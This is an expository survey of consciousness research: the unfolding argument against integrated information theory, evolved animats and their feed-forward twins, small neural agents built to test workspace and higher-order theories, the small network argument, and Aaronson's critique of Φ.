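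Kleiner and Hoel prove that such a substitute exists for every possible report if two conditions hold. The theory must be minimally informative, which roughly means that its predictions are not the same for every system. Reports and internal data must also be independent, so that the internal data can vary while the reports stay the same. Under these conditions, either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false. The result affects nearly all theories that base their predictions on what happens inside a system.

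One way to avoid this objection is to make a theory's predictions depend on reports. In the extreme case, a theory might equate being conscious of something with being disposed to report it. The prediction and the inference would then use the same data and always match, so no experiment could count against the theory. Kleiner and Hoel think this problem affects behaviourist theories and arguably global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely.

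The argument depends mostly on the independence condition, which Kleiner and Hoel apply to every system that could, in principle, take part in the experiment. Designed networks show that reports and internal data can vary independently in some of these systems, but it is much less clear that they can in living people. Nobody has replaced the feedback in a person's brain with feed-forward wiring and left the person's reports intact. The theorem is therefore a serious problem for a theory that claims to cover all physical systems, as IIT does, and a smaller one for a theory of human consciousness.

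### A tollbooth with two circuits

Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, use the example of a tollbooth circuit small enough to build on a table. The tollbooth lifts its barrier after receiving eight quarters, so the circuit must step through eight internal states, which requires three bits. They design two versions that differ in the binary labels assigned to these states. In the first, the labels were assigned at random and happened to produce a circuit with feedback and positive Φ in every state. In the second, they were chosen so that signals run in only one direction, which makes Φ zero. Both circuits lift the barrier in state 000 and need the same amount of memory.

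Whether this example refutes IIT depends on how researchers infer consciousness. If they infer it from what the tollbooth does, they must reach the same conclusion about both circuits, and IIT is false because its predictions for the two differ. If they infer it from how the bits depend on one another, they use the same facts that IIT's predictions are based on, so IIT is unfalsifiable. In general, Hanson and Walker require a theory's predictions to stay the same under any change to a system that doesn't affect the inference. They don't say which kind of inference is right.

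They also claim that the choice of logic gates doesn't affect Φ as long as the bits depend on one another in the same way. This holds only if the bits are the right units, since the Φ of the 72-gate animat depended on the grain.

Hanson and Walker accuse IIT's supporters of inconsistency. In the laboratory, supporters infer consciousness from what people report and whether they are asleep, but they appeal to wiring when they say that a feed-forward circuit is unconscious even if it behaves exactly like a recurrent one. The accusation assumes that we should infer consciousness in the same way for people and circuits. IIT's supporters deny this, so they need to explain why a report is good evidence of consciousness in a person but poor evidence in a circuit.

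### Why trust a report?

In a 2020 reply, Albantakis objects that first-person experience validates the reports of healthy adults, and that a substituted system would lack this validation.

Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), three of whom (Usher, Negro and Tsuchiya) had published earlier replies, develop the same idea in *When philosophical nuance matters*. They say that if an alert person looks straight at a clear picture, we can infer without asking her that she sees it, because we know that we would. They accept a report as evidence under three conditions: there is no reason to suspect a lie, the path from experience to speech is working, and the speaker resembles us in brain structure and information processing. A feed-forward robot fails the third condition, so its words are weaker evidence than the same words from a person.

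In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply that first-person experience becomes scientific evidence only when it is expressed in something others can observe. Even experiments that don't ask for reports depend on signs such as involuntary eye movements, which researchers have already matched to reports.

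They also argue, more ambitiously, that accepting IIT would mean rejecting its foundation. In their view, IIT separates consciousness from anything measurable, which makes experience a by-product with no causal power, and then nobody can trust reports about experience. But IIT's axioms, its starting claims about what every experience is like, rest on such reports.

The charge of idleness goes too far, because two mechanisms can produce the same movement without either being idle. If one animat turns its motor on with a copying loop and another does so with a row of units, the loop still turns on the first animat's motor. The worry about the axioms is harder to answer. A feed-forward twin of an IIT researcher would also say that its experience is unified and definite, so that statement can't by itself be evidence of such an experience. IIT's supporters can ask readers to check the axioms against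 their own experience, but other people's agreement then counts as evidence only because those people are built like the reader.

### Is evidence from the brain circular?

Usher and colleagues also reject the fourth premise. Researchers could use magnetic pulses to disrupt feedback in one area of their own brains and notice whether their experience changes. The result would be evidence for or against the claim that human experience needs feedback, and they could interpret it without assuming a theory.

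This seems to answer the charge of circularity, but the pulses would disrupt the area's function along with its feedback, so a functionalist could attribute any fading of experience to the lost function. To separate the two, researchers would need to replace the feedback with feed-forward circuits that did the same job, as in the implant example, but then reports would stay the same by design. Trying the implant on oneself might not help either, because the parts of the brain that form judgements about experience would receive the same signals as before.

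Usher and colleagues accept that their experiment couldn't show whether feedback is necessary in every kind of system. As one option, they offer a "humility principle", under which researchers test theories on humans and, for now, say nothing about beings very different from us. This protects IIT from the unfolding argument but considerably limits where the theory can be applied. Someone who adopts the principle can't use IIT to deny experience to the computer that Findlay and colleagues analysed, or to attribute experience to an integrated animat.

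The evidence from humans doesn't settle the dispute. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood*, distinguish strong IIT, which identifies experience with the theory's quantities in every system, from weak IIT, which looks for correlates of consciousness in particular experiments. The best-known result is that the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse is more varied and widespread when people are conscious than when they are in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. This supports weak IIT, but it arguably also fits global workspace theory. Barrett and colleagues add that nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system.

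### Does the argument also rule out functionalism?

Functionalists define a mental state by its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. Doerig and colleagues think functionalist theories escape the unfolding argument because unfolding changes a network's wiring but not its function. They sketch a feed-forward version of a global workspace, in which each layer copies its content to the next and other networks can read that content at any point.

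Usher and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would also rule out functionalism, because different algorithms can produce the same behaviour, just as different wiring can. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a robot, Blockhead, that converses like a person by looking up every reply in an enormous table. If identical behaviour puts claims about wiring beyond science, it should also put claims about algorithms beyond science, including the claim that people have a global workspace and Blockhead doesn't. Usher and colleagues consider this absurd, because cognitive scientists have learned a great deal about the algorithms behind behaviour, and they conclude that the argument must contain a mistake.

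Herzog and colleagues answer that a workspace defined by its function would also exist in a lookup table. They say that a theorem shows the same input-output function is possible with and without feedback, but that there is no such theorem for a workspace. Usher and colleagues object that a workspace and its lookup table are different algorithms that share only their behaviour, so a theory that treats them alike is a form of behaviourism. Albantakis asks which behaviours would show that a lookup table implements a workspace.

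If functionalists define a mental state's role to include how the system processes information internally, the reasoning of the unfolding argument applies to their theories too. If they include only behaviour, they avoid that argument but risk making their theories unfalsifiable, as Kleiner and Hoel warn.

Thought experiments don't favour either side. It is hard to believe that the woman with the implant no longer hears the music she is enjoying, which favours functionalism. Block's "China brain", in which a huge number of people with telephones take over the work of the neurons in someone's brain and together control a body, counts against it. Many readers doubt that this crowd could taste chocolate ice cream, but a functionalist can insist that it could. The example is also awkward for structural theories, because the telephone calls preserve the brain's pattern of connections.

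### Is the twin really equivalent?

One objection to the second premise is that unfolded networks are larger than the originals and match them only for a limited time. The tollbooth circuits avoid both problems, but not every network has an equivalent that does.

Usher and colleagues also reject the second premise, but they don't rely on this, because Herzog and colleagues have a version of the argument that doesn't need unfolding. In that version, a computer simulation of a person's brain controls a robot, which responds to every test as the person would. Findlay and colleagues' 117-unit computer is a small, exact example of such a simulation.

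*Time consciousness* (2021) points out that unfolding assumes time is divided into discrete moments. The original system and its unfolded version receive an input at one moment and give an output at the same later moment, so they differ only in how they produce it. Anyone who thinks that experience depends on continuous change may doubt that a description in discrete moments captures what matters in a brain. The assumption is exactly true of animats, which update in steps.

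Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, distinguish equivalence at the boundary from equivalence in mechanism. Two systems are equivalent at the boundary if they give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. They are equivalent in mechanism only if they also respond in matching ways when someone intervenes on their internal parts.

Their example has two binary units, *x* and *y*, an input *u*, and *x* as the output:

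*x* (next) = *y*, *y* (next) = *x* XOR *u*

If an experimenter starts with everything off and holds *y* on, the output turns on at the next step and stays on. The unfolded version has a separate unit for *y* at each step, so the experimenter would have to hold all of them on to get the same result. Turning on just one makes the output turn on only every second step. A lookup table that stores only the right outputs has nothing that corresponds to *y*. The three systems therefore have different mechanisms, even though they can all produce the same outputs from the same inputs (the unfolded one for a limited time).

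An opponent could reply that holding many units on is still an intervention, so the difference matters only if a single lasting part is important in its own right. Kanai and Ma deliberately leave open whether such a part is important for consciousness. They are functionalists, and they argue that if consciousness depends on internal causal organisation, a simulation that truly reproduced that organisation would have the same experience as the original.

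### What finite experiments can establish

Once researchers may look inside a network, claims about its mechanism become testable, within limits that He and colleagues calculate. To establish such a claim with an error rate of at most α, an experimenter needs on average at least

ln(1/α) ÷ *D*

trials, where *D* is the evidence each trial gives against the most similar mechanism that would make the claim false. With a 5% error rate and *D* = 0.1, this comes to about 30 trials. If the experimenter sees only inputs and outputs that both mechanisms share, *D* is zero and no number of trials is enough.

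Recording only some of a network's units can also leave φ almost undetermined. In one four-unit parity network, leaving one unit unrecorded made the data compatible with any φ from 0 to 1.13 bits. The largest possible φ for four units is 1.21 bits, and any valid 95% interval would be at least 1.02 bits wide on average, however long the recording. In a five-unit example with two units hidden, observation alone couldn't distinguish two networks with different φ, but setting one of the hidden units once did.

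Even with full access to a system, φ can be hard to measure because a tiny change in the system sometimes makes it jump. In one network, an arbitrarily small drop in one unit's reliability cut φ from 1.13 bits to 0.33. Near such jumps, no method can estimate φ accurately in every case, but an experimenter can still show that φ exceeds some threshold. For one set of networks, it took about 39,000 observed transitions to show that φ was above 1.004 bits.

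These results weaken the claim that causal structure cannot be studied experimentally. But He and colleagues address only whether experiments can measure φ, which leaves open whether φ is consciousness.

### Every measurement on one pair of animats

The copying loop and its 35-unit twin can be used to examine the measurements one by one. Suppose each brain has one sensor and one motor. The motor copies unit A in the first animat and the output unit that matches A in the second. All units are initially off. The animats make the same movements, so in the same environment their sensors receive the same readings.

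| Measurement | Animat with the loop | Feed-forward twin | Different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score in a 36-step trial | same | same | no |
| Movements for any sensor readings over 36 steps | same | same | no |
| Delay before the first response | two steps | two steps | no |
| Movements long after one signal | motor keeps turning on every second step | motor stops responding after 36 steps | yes |
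| Number of hidden units | 2 | 35 | yes |
| Energy use, if someone built them | probably lower | probably higher | probably |
| Recording from hidden units after one signal | activity passes back and forth between A and B | activity travels once along the row | yes |
| Turning on one hidden unit for one step | motor turns on every second step from then on | effect dies out; the last unit in the row causes one response | yes |
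| Removing one hidden unit | without B, the motor responds only once to each signal | without the 20th unit in the row, only the later responses disappear | yes |
| Φ under IIT 3.0, with the sensor off | 1 | 0 | yes |

The Φ values in the last row aren't independent evidence, since Φ comes from the transition matrix that the recordings and interventions reveal. A longer trial would distinguish this twin from the loop, but a twin with a longer row of units would match the loop for longer.

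An experimenter can therefore easily tell which brain contains a loop. But the measurements are evidence about experience only if the experimenter already has a reason to connect them with it. In people, that reason comes from knowing what it is like to be a person. The animats differ so much from us that Usher and colleagues' third condition fails for both, and the loop gives us no more reason to believe one than the other.

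The two animats make the same movements, but they store different information and use different algorithms. The loop's two units record only whether past signals arrived on odd or even steps, while the row records exactly when each signal arrived over the last 34 steps. A functionalist who cares about algorithms would therefore also call the animats different, and would have no better way than an IIT supporter to find out whether the difference matters to experience.

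## Agents built to test other theories of consciousness

Researchers also build agents based on theories of consciousness unrelated to integrated information. They give an agent a component that is essential to consciousness according to one of these theories, train the agent on a task, then damage the component to see which abilities the agent loses. These agents are usually much larger than animats, and their designers add the component by hand rather than letting it evolve.

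In Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, many specialised processes work unconsciously and compete for access to a shared workspace. Information becomes conscious when it is broadcast through this workspace.

According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. For example, a brain that registered a red light without representing itself as seeing the light would not consciously see it.

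According to Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention and other people's. The model represents attention as something ethereal, so people believe they have a non-physical inner awareness.

Early workspace models simulated known psychological effects. In *Ongoing spontaneous activity controls access to consciousness*, Dehaene and Changeux (2005) used a highly simplified network to explain inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice an obvious but irrelevant stimulus. In their account, activity the network generates by itself controls whether a stimulus enters the workspace. Such a model can show how a workspace might produce the effect, but not whether having a workspace is enough for consciousness.

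### An agent with removable parts

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, compared four kinds of agent in small grid worlds:

| Agent | Memory | Added component |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | none | none |
| A1 | 64 recurrent units | none |
| B1 | 64 recurrent units | workspace with four slots |
| B2 | 64 recurrent units | workspace and self-model |

The self-model, which stands in for higher-order theories, receives the contents of the workspace, the state of the recurrent units and the action the agent is about to take, but no input from the world. (Wilterson and Graziano built a neural-network agent with an attention schema in 2021, but none of Phua's agents has one.) Phua's agents learned by imitating an algorithm that had the right answers, and then acted on their own. For the main comparisons, Phua trained 20 copies of each agent from different random starting points.

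In the first experiment, B2 saw one of two noisy cues and had to move to the matching zone. On half the trials, it then gave a confidence rating between 0 and 1. A rating above 0.5 counted as a bet, which won or lost a point, and a lower rating counted as opting out. Phua tested the trained agents with the self-model intact and again with its output replaced by zeros.

Accuracy hardly changed, at 88.5% with the self-model and 88.2% without it, but the confidence ratings no longer distinguished correct trials from incorrect ones. With the self-model, there was a 92% chance that the agent would be more confident on a randomly chosen correct trial than on an incorrect one. Without it, the chance was exactly 50%, because the agent gave a rating of about 0.54 on every trial. Phua compares this to blindsight, in which patients respond to visual stimuli better than chance without being aware of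 them.

Removing the self-model was almost bound to make the confidence ratings uninformative and leave the actions unchanged, because the ratings depended only on the self-model, while the actions depended directly on the workspace. A more interesting result is that the intact self-model reduced 89 inputs to about two dimensions that still predicted whether the agent was right, although Phua had trained it to do this using feedback on whether each decision was correct. Fitz (2025), in *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, outlines a programme to look for self-models that emerge without anyone designing them, in networks that communicate with one another, but the programme has not yet produced results.

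In a control experiment, Phua disabled the workspace but left the self-model running, to test whether it would become overconfident with nothing to monitor. Its ratings fell to chance instead, and the agent opted out more often.

### Narrowing the workspace

In the second experiment, B1 saw two cues, a colour and a type of object. It had to remember both while moving through a room, then report one early and the other late. Phua reduced the number of slots in the workspace:

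| Slots | Both reports correct | Broadcast index |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.5% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 28.1% | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0% | none |

(The paper gives the effect of going from four slots to two as 9.70 standard deviations in its results and 1.65 in its discussion. The averages and spreads it reports fit the larger figure.)

Phua concludes that the agents need the workspace to access information. This is true of these agents because Phua sent the cues only to the workspace. A0 and A1 have no workspace, so they never received the cues and could only guess. Their accuracy was about 15% to 16%, compared with 91% for B1. The experiment therefore can't show that a workspace works better than ordinary recurrent memory.

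The broadcast index is also less informative than it looks. It measures how evenly each slot's similarity to the other slots is spread:

index for one slot = 1 − Σ (share of its total similarity that comes from each other slot)²

If four slots all resemble one another equally, each has three neighbours with a share of 1/3, so the index is 1 − 3 × (1/3)² = 2/3. With only two slots, each has one neighbour with a share of 1, so the index is zero whatever the slots contain. The formula would therefore give roughly the same fall, from 0.66 to 0.03, for any workspace that lost two of its four slots.

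Phua also tested whether a decoder could read the stimulus from the agent's internal state when the agent could not report it. In a pilot with five copies of the agent, the decoder worked about equally well with one to four workspace slots, but failed with none. Phua loosely compares this drop to ignition, the sudden jump in activity that workspace theorists predict when information becomes conscious. But the drop is to be expected, because removing all the slots removes the only place that stores the information. The workspace in B1 also fills its slots in order, so it lacks the competition for entry that is central to the theory.

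### Adding noise

The third experiment added random noise to the workspace slots. Noise at 4% of the size of the signal cut B1's accuracy from 100% to 75%, and at 10% B1 did little better than guessing. Two standard remedies, including training with noise, didn't help. B2 still scored above 80% when the noise was half the size of the signal.

B2 remained robust to noise when Phua switched off the self-model and let the actions depend directly on the workspace, so the self-model wasn't filtering out the noise while the agent acted. Phua's general conclusion is still that a workspace provides broadcasting while higher-order mechanisms provide "quality control". Training with a self-model may have made the workspace more stable, but the study doesn't establish this. The size of B2's advantage is also uncertain, because two of the five copies of B2 in a pilot fell to 75% accuracy when the noise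 was only about 17% of the signal.

### A brain-stimulation measure that came out backwards

Phua tested a measure related to IIT, but didn't calculate Φ. The measure is based on the perturbational complexity index, which measures how hard the human brain's response to a magnetic pulse is to compress. The index is higher when people are conscious. Phua's version injects a pulse of noise into an agent, records the states that follow, converts them to zeros and ones, and compresses them.

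If this measure tracked integration in any system, one would expect B1 to score highest, because so much of its processing depends on a shared workspace. It scored lowest:

| Agent | Complexity (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| A0, feed-forward | 0.84 ± 0.18 |
| A1, recurrent | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| B1, workspace | 0.33 ± 0.02 |

The feed-forward agent scored highest, although its Φ would be zero. Phua suggests that a shared workspace makes the parts of an agent behave alike, so their activity is easier to compress. The other agents may have scored highly because the noise made their activity disordered, and disorder is hard to compress but has little to do with integration.

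Phua takes the result as a warning against applying the measure to artificial agents, not as evidence against IIT or the use of the measure in people, and that seems right. It isn't clear that B1 is more integrated than A1 in IIT's sense, because B1's workspace sends information to the part of the network that chooses actions, which doesn't require a loop. The procedure also can't have been identical for all three agents, because it perturbs and records the workspace, which A0 and A1 lack.

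### Better performance and experience

These experiments can show that a component helps an agent do something, but only for a particular task and wiring, and the benefits may not extend to other conditions. When Phua compared agents in unfamiliar conditions, those with a higher broadcast index tended to lose more accuracy.

Removing B2's self-model changed its confidence ratings, but showing that a component matters for experience would take a different kind of evidence. Supporters of any theory can accept this result, because an agent needs some mechanism to estimate its own accuracy. A higher-order theorist would add that the self-model makes a state conscious, but the ratings neither support nor contradict that claim. Phua limits the study to whether information is available for report and action, and argues that a mechanism is unlikely to explain consciousness in brains if it fails to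 have its predicted effects even in a simple agent. On this view, the agents could provide evidence against a theory but couldn't confirm it.

Phua also states that none of the agents is conscious, even though B1 passes tests based on workspace theory and B2 passes tests based on higher-order theory. Anyone who denies that B1 is conscious must think either that it doesn't really meet workspace theory's criteria or that meeting them isn't enough for consciousness.

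### The small network argument

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, had raised this problem in a more extreme form. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A theory proposes that some mechanism is sufficient for consciousness.
2. A network of fewer than ten neurons can have that mechanism.
3. Such a network isn't conscious.

The mechanism therefore isn't sufficient. All but the last of these examples come from their paper. The last comes from *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020), which extends the argument to workspace and higher-order theories.

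| Proposed basis of consciousness | Small network that has it |
|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | two neurons that connect to each other |
| A loop of perception and action | a thermostat, modelled as a sensory neuron and an output neuron |
| Synchronised activity | three interconnected neurons that fire together |
| Competition stabilised by feedback | seven neurons |
| Complexity | nine neurons in three weakly connected clusters |
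| Global workspace | two outer neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace |

Herzog and colleagues see no reason to think that a row of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its neighbours, would be any more conscious than a row of three. They use this example to answer the objection that consciousness needs many more neurons. They also reject the objection that their network is too simple, because its nine neurons already score highly on one measure of complexity. However, each of those nine neurons can have as many states as necessary, so the network is small only in its number of neurons.

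The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which rests on intuition. Nobody has evidence that a two-neuron network lacks experience, or that it has any.

### Accept, add or limit

One response is to accept that small networks can be conscious, as Lamme does in his recurrent processing theory and as supporters of IIT do. Some functional theorists agree. According to *Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures* (2023), a small network with the right functional organisation is conscious, even if its experience is simple and limited in what it can represent.

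Doerig and colleagues object that this makes a theory's criterion arbitrary, because there is no data on small networks to constrain it. They add that if ten neurons can be conscious, a human brain may contain billions of conscious subsystems, and a theory must explain why a person seems to have only one consciousness. IIT addresses this with its exclusion rule. Doerig and colleagues reply that a larger system always has at least as much Φ as its parts, so the rule might leave only the universe conscious. But in the four-unit example from the 2014 animat study, three units had a higher Φ than all four together.

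Most workspace theorists prefer to add conditions. Dehaene and his colleagues said in 1998 that their simple model did not fully describe a conscious workspace. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, apply workspace theory to AI agents and accept that a system of five neurons might come close to meeting their conditions. They sympathise with the objection that such a system must lack something, but point out that most functional theories face it because simplicity is a virtue in a theory. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) describes a small recurrent network that meets the paper's formal criteria but isn't a plausible candidate for consciousness, because it lacks self-modelling, global availability and continuity over time.

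The additions could replace the original theory as the explanation of consciousness. If B1 isn't conscious because it has no self-model, perhaps the self-model matters more than the workspace. Albantakis calls it unscientific to add a minimum size or a biological requirement merely to avoid an uncomfortable conclusion. An addition is easier to defend if it also explains something about human experience, such as why people are aware of some stimuli and not others.

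A theory can also be limited to humans and similar animals. The philosopher Jonathan Birch describes a cautious reading of workspace theory, on which a global broadcast network is sufficient for consciousness in a healthy adult human. People's reports support this reading well. But as *The search for invertebrate consciousness* explains, no other animal has the full human network, and the theory doesn't specify how much simpler a network could be and still suffice. Theories that tie consciousness to a specific part of the human brain, such as Rodolfo Llinás's theory of loops between the thalamus and cortex, have a similar limitation.

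Limiting a theory's scope avoids the small network argument, but the theory then doesn't cover animats or most animals. Doerig and colleagues think a good theory should cover other systems. According to *Comparing theories of consciousness*, some commentators objected that Doerig and colleagues considered only a functionalist approach in their criteria.

### One small network, several verdicts

A standard animat with two sensors (P and Q), two hidden units (A and B) and two motors can serve as a tiny workspace. A turns on if P or B was on, and B turns on if Q or A was on. Both motors receive input from both hidden units. A signal from either sensor therefore enters the loop between A and B, keeps circulating, and reaches both motors.

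| Present state | IIT 3.0 | Workspace theory, read loosely |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors off, no signal in the loop | Φ = 1, so conscious | nothing to broadcast, so not conscious |
| Sensors off, signal circulating | Φ = 1, so conscious | conscious of the signal |
| P on, signal circulating | Φ = 0, so not conscious | conscious of the signal |

When P is on, A turns on regardless of what B does, so B has no effect on A and the two units are not integrated. When both sensors are off, A and B copy each other and form a complex even if neither is active. This follows from IIT's general claim that silent neurons can contribute to experience as long as they could affect one another. Workspace theories instead imply that there is nothing to be conscious of when the workspace is empty.

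The IIT column is exact, although it would change under a different version of IIT. The workspace column depends on how one reads the theory. P and Q don't compete for access, so on a stricter reading the network has no workspace and is never conscious. Adding a few units could create competition, but a theorist might then require more specialised processes or something closer to the human cortex.

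Higher-order theories are even harder to apply. B usually turns on after A does, and one could call this a representation of A's state. The network then has a higher-order state if such a representation is enough, but not if the state must be a thought in the ordinary sense. Doerig and colleagues describe this as a dilemma. If a theory requires only a simple mechanism, small networks qualify as conscious, but if it requires a richer, vaguer one, it is unclear which systems other than humans qualify. Attention schema theory gives a clearer answer for this network, which doesn't select between its inputs and so has no attention to model. But the same problem arises with more complicated networks, because the theory doesn't yet specify exactly what counts as modelling attention.

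Resolving these uncertainties would take a definition that lets two people agree on whether a given transition probability matrix contains a workspace or a higher-order state. More experiments on this network wouldn't resolve them. Even with such a definition, the theories might concern different aspects of the network. Chandaria and colleagues classify theories by the level of description each theory treats as critical, such as the computation a system performs or its causal structure, and a single network can be described at every level.

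Lenore and Manuel Blum have tried to make workspace theory more precise with their Conscious Turing Machine, a simple mathematical model from theoretical computer science. According to Albantakis, it is meant to capture the minimal requirements for experience, not just to simulate a brain. Its processors broadcast information in an inner language called Brainish, which the Blums consider a key part of the feeling of consciousness. But they haven't yet worked out Brainish in detail or specified exactly what the feeling consists of, and they suggest that IIT might explain it.

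## What a small simulated agent cannot show about minds

Researchers can know every state and connection of the six-unit workspace animat and still not know whether it experiences anything. The same is true of the animats in IIT research.

### No independent sign of experience

To test a measure of consciousness in people, researchers try to change what someone experiences while keeping everything else constant. Tononi and Koch describe one way to do this. One eye is shown a red grating and the other a green one. People see one grating and then the other, rather than a mixture, and the two switch every few seconds although the images never change. They press a button to report which one they see, and researchers look for brain activity that switches at the same times.

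Reports can mislead or be missing. A sleepwalker may talk without experiencing anything, and a dreamer may lie still while having vivid experiences. But researchers can wake the dreamer and ask about the dream, and they know from their own dreams that dreaming is an experience.

Nothing comparable is available for an animat. Someone could give a block-catcher a third motor, evolve it to turn on whenever a large block is overhead, and label it "I see a large block". But that motor, like the other two, would turn on because the fitness formula rewarded it, so the label would add no evidence. Aaronson (2019), in *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, describes the general difficulty as the lack of an independent "consciousness-meter" for calibrating a theory's predictions.

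Albantakis accepts this limit and uses small models to work out predictions that researchers can then test on people. Tononi and Boly likewise hold that we can only infer consciousness in anyone but ourselves. So experiments on people would have to make IIT credible before an animat's Φ gave us reason to believe anything about its experience, and even then the animat's Φ wouldn't test IIT.

The inference also gets weaker as systems become less like us. Tononi and Koch ask whether a bee navigating a maze is more like a person deciding which way to turn or a person typing without thinking about the keys. They don't know, although a bee has about 800,000 neurons and behaves in complicated ways. An animat is even less like us, with a handful of units and three possible movements.

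### The model and the machine that runs it

The best block-catcher's Φ describes a transition probability matrix. The physical object is a computer, which has a different causal structure. The animat's units A and B are entries in the computer's memory. The processor reads A's value, looks up the result in a table, and writes it to B's entry, so A's entry doesn't itself act on B's. The same processor, with the same wiring, can run some animats with high Φ and others with none.

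Under IIT, only physical units that affect one another can form a complex, so a simulated block-catcher isn't conscious, however high its calculated Φ. Findlay and colleagues analysed an example of this, a computer that simulates a system called PQRS without sharing its causal structure. A functionalist can reply that the simulated animat has whatever experience its organisation supports, but on that view Φ has no special importance.

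The published values are therefore those that a physical system would have if its units interacted as the matrix describes and if those units were the right ones to analyse.

Putting the program in a robot wouldn't satisfy these conditions, because the robot's controller would still be an ordinary processor. Someone would have to build the hidden units as separate physical parts and wire them together as in the diagram. Described at that grain, the device would have the animat's matrix, and under IIT it might be conscious.

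Even so, the device's actual Φ might differ from the paper value. Its parts would be made of transistors, and Φ could be higher at another grain, as the 72-gate block-catcher showed. The device might also be part of a more integrated system that included some of the surrounding electronics, in which case its hidden units would not be a complex.

Barrett and colleagues think that nobody could complete the calculation for a real device, because IIT's formulas aren't well defined for real physical systems. The formulas need the probability of each next state given only the present one, at every possible grain. At many grains, the next state also depends on earlier states. In the two-unit copying loop, for example, the present state of both units determines their next state. But if we record only A, each reading matches the one from two steps earlier, and we can't use the present reading to predict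 the next.

Applying integrated information theory (IIT) to physical systems raises two further problems. Real components can be divided down to particles, and nobody has worked out how to search all the resulting levels of detail. Many physical quantities, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane, also vary continuously. IIT starts by treating all states as equally likely, which has no clear meaning for a continuous quantity unless its range has firm limits.

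A digital circuit with a clock avoids some of this, since its designers make it behave as if it had discrete states and steps. But under IIT, designers can't choose the grain. Barrett and colleagues suggest reformulating the theory in terms of continuous fields, like those in fundamental physics, but are agnostic about whether a successful revision is possible.

### From eight units to billions

Albantakis compares small networks with the Ising model in physics, in which each particle points up or down and affects only its neighbours. The model is crude, but it captures how a magnet suddenly loses its magnetism at a critical temperature. Physicists can trust it because they can check it against real magnets. Nobody can measure Φ in a brain to see whether it follows the trends found in animats, so whether a result carries over to brains depends on the kind of result.

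| Result from small networks | Basis | In a much larger network |
|---|---|---|
| A network with no loops has zero Φ | follows from the definition | still true |
| Sensors that receive no feedback, and motors that send none, are outside the complex | follows from the definition | still true |
| A feed-forward network can match one with feedback for a fixed number of steps | theorem | still true, though the match may need a huge number of units |
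| Larger units can be more integrated than the smaller units they consist of | examples | can happen, but nobody knows how often |
| Integration becomes more common as tasks need more memory | trend in evolved animats | unknown |
| Animats with better sensors often evolve no integration | trend in one set of tasks | unknown |

The trends come from animats that have few hidden units, use no energy, and keep the same wiring for life. Changing any of these might change the results. Feedback might be even more useful in a task that required an animal to remember something for years, because storing the past in a row of units would take far too many.

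The first three results hold for networks of any size, but they apply to a brain only if it meets their conditions. This limits IIT's explanation of why the cerebellum doesn't contribute to consciousness. Two modules with no connections between them have zero Φ as a pair, whatever their size. But Albantakis describes the cerebellum as modular and *primarily* feed-forward, so it may have some feedback. The small networks make it plausible that the cerebellum has low Φ, but they don't prove it.

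Barrett and colleagues also object when researchers say they have approximated Φ in a brain. An approximation has a known limit on its error. For example, Newton's theory gives an approximate path for a rocket, and physicists can calculate how far it might differ from the path Einstein's theory gives. A country's gross domestic product is only a proxy for its standard of living, because no formula connects the two. Barrett and colleagues regard every measure of integration taken from brain recordings as a proxy for Φ, including the index based on the brain's response to a magnetic pulse.

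Small networks can help test a proxy for Φ, because researchers can calculate both Φ and the proxy for the same network. Barrett and colleagues mention proof-of-principle examples that relate the magnetic-pulse index to an earlier version of Φ in networks of logic gates. But a close match in a network of a few gates doesn't limit how far the proxy could be from Φ in a brain.

### Aaronson's grid

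A theory can give exact values for simple systems that are still implausible. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), Aaronson argued that IIT attributes enormous amounts of consciousness to systems that obviously have none.

He used a simplified version of an early definition of Φ. For a cut that divides a system into parts A and B,

Φ(A, B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

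where EI(A→B) is the uncertainty about B's next state when A starts in a random state and B starts in a known one. It is high if B depends heavily on A. The system's Φ is the value at its weakest cut, after a correction for cuts that split off only a small part.

Aaronson's example is a system of *n* numbers, each between 0 and *p* − 1, where *p* is a large prime. At each step, the numbers are the coefficients of a polynomial, and the polynomial's values at *n* points replace them. Every new number depends on all the old ones. DVD players do similar arithmetic to correct errors on a scratched disc.

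This system is so thoroughly integrated that all its cuts tie after the correction, and the definition doesn't say which one to use. Aaronson got round this by keeping only half of the outputs and repeating each of them. The change makes the system *less* integrated in the ordinary sense, but it gives a definite answer:

Φ = (*n*/2) · log₂ *p*

This is half the information the system can hold. Aaronson says that with about 10¹⁴ numbers, its Φ would exceed any plausible limit for a human brain.

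Aaronson says the wiring can be sparse if it forms an expander, a network in which any group of gates connects to a larger group on the other side. Three wires per gate can be enough. This is his reply to the objection that no real circuit connects every part to every other. The gates can be XOR gates, which do nothing anyone would call intelligent.

Tononi accepted the conclusion in a 14-page reply, which Aaronson quotes and answers in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi added that an expander isn't necessary, because a large square grid of XOR gates would also be conscious. A grid with a million gates has 1,000 on each side, so a cut down the middle severs about 1,000 connections, and Φ grows roughly with the square root of the number of gates. Cutting a single row of gates severs only one connection, however long the row is, so the row's Φ stays tiny.

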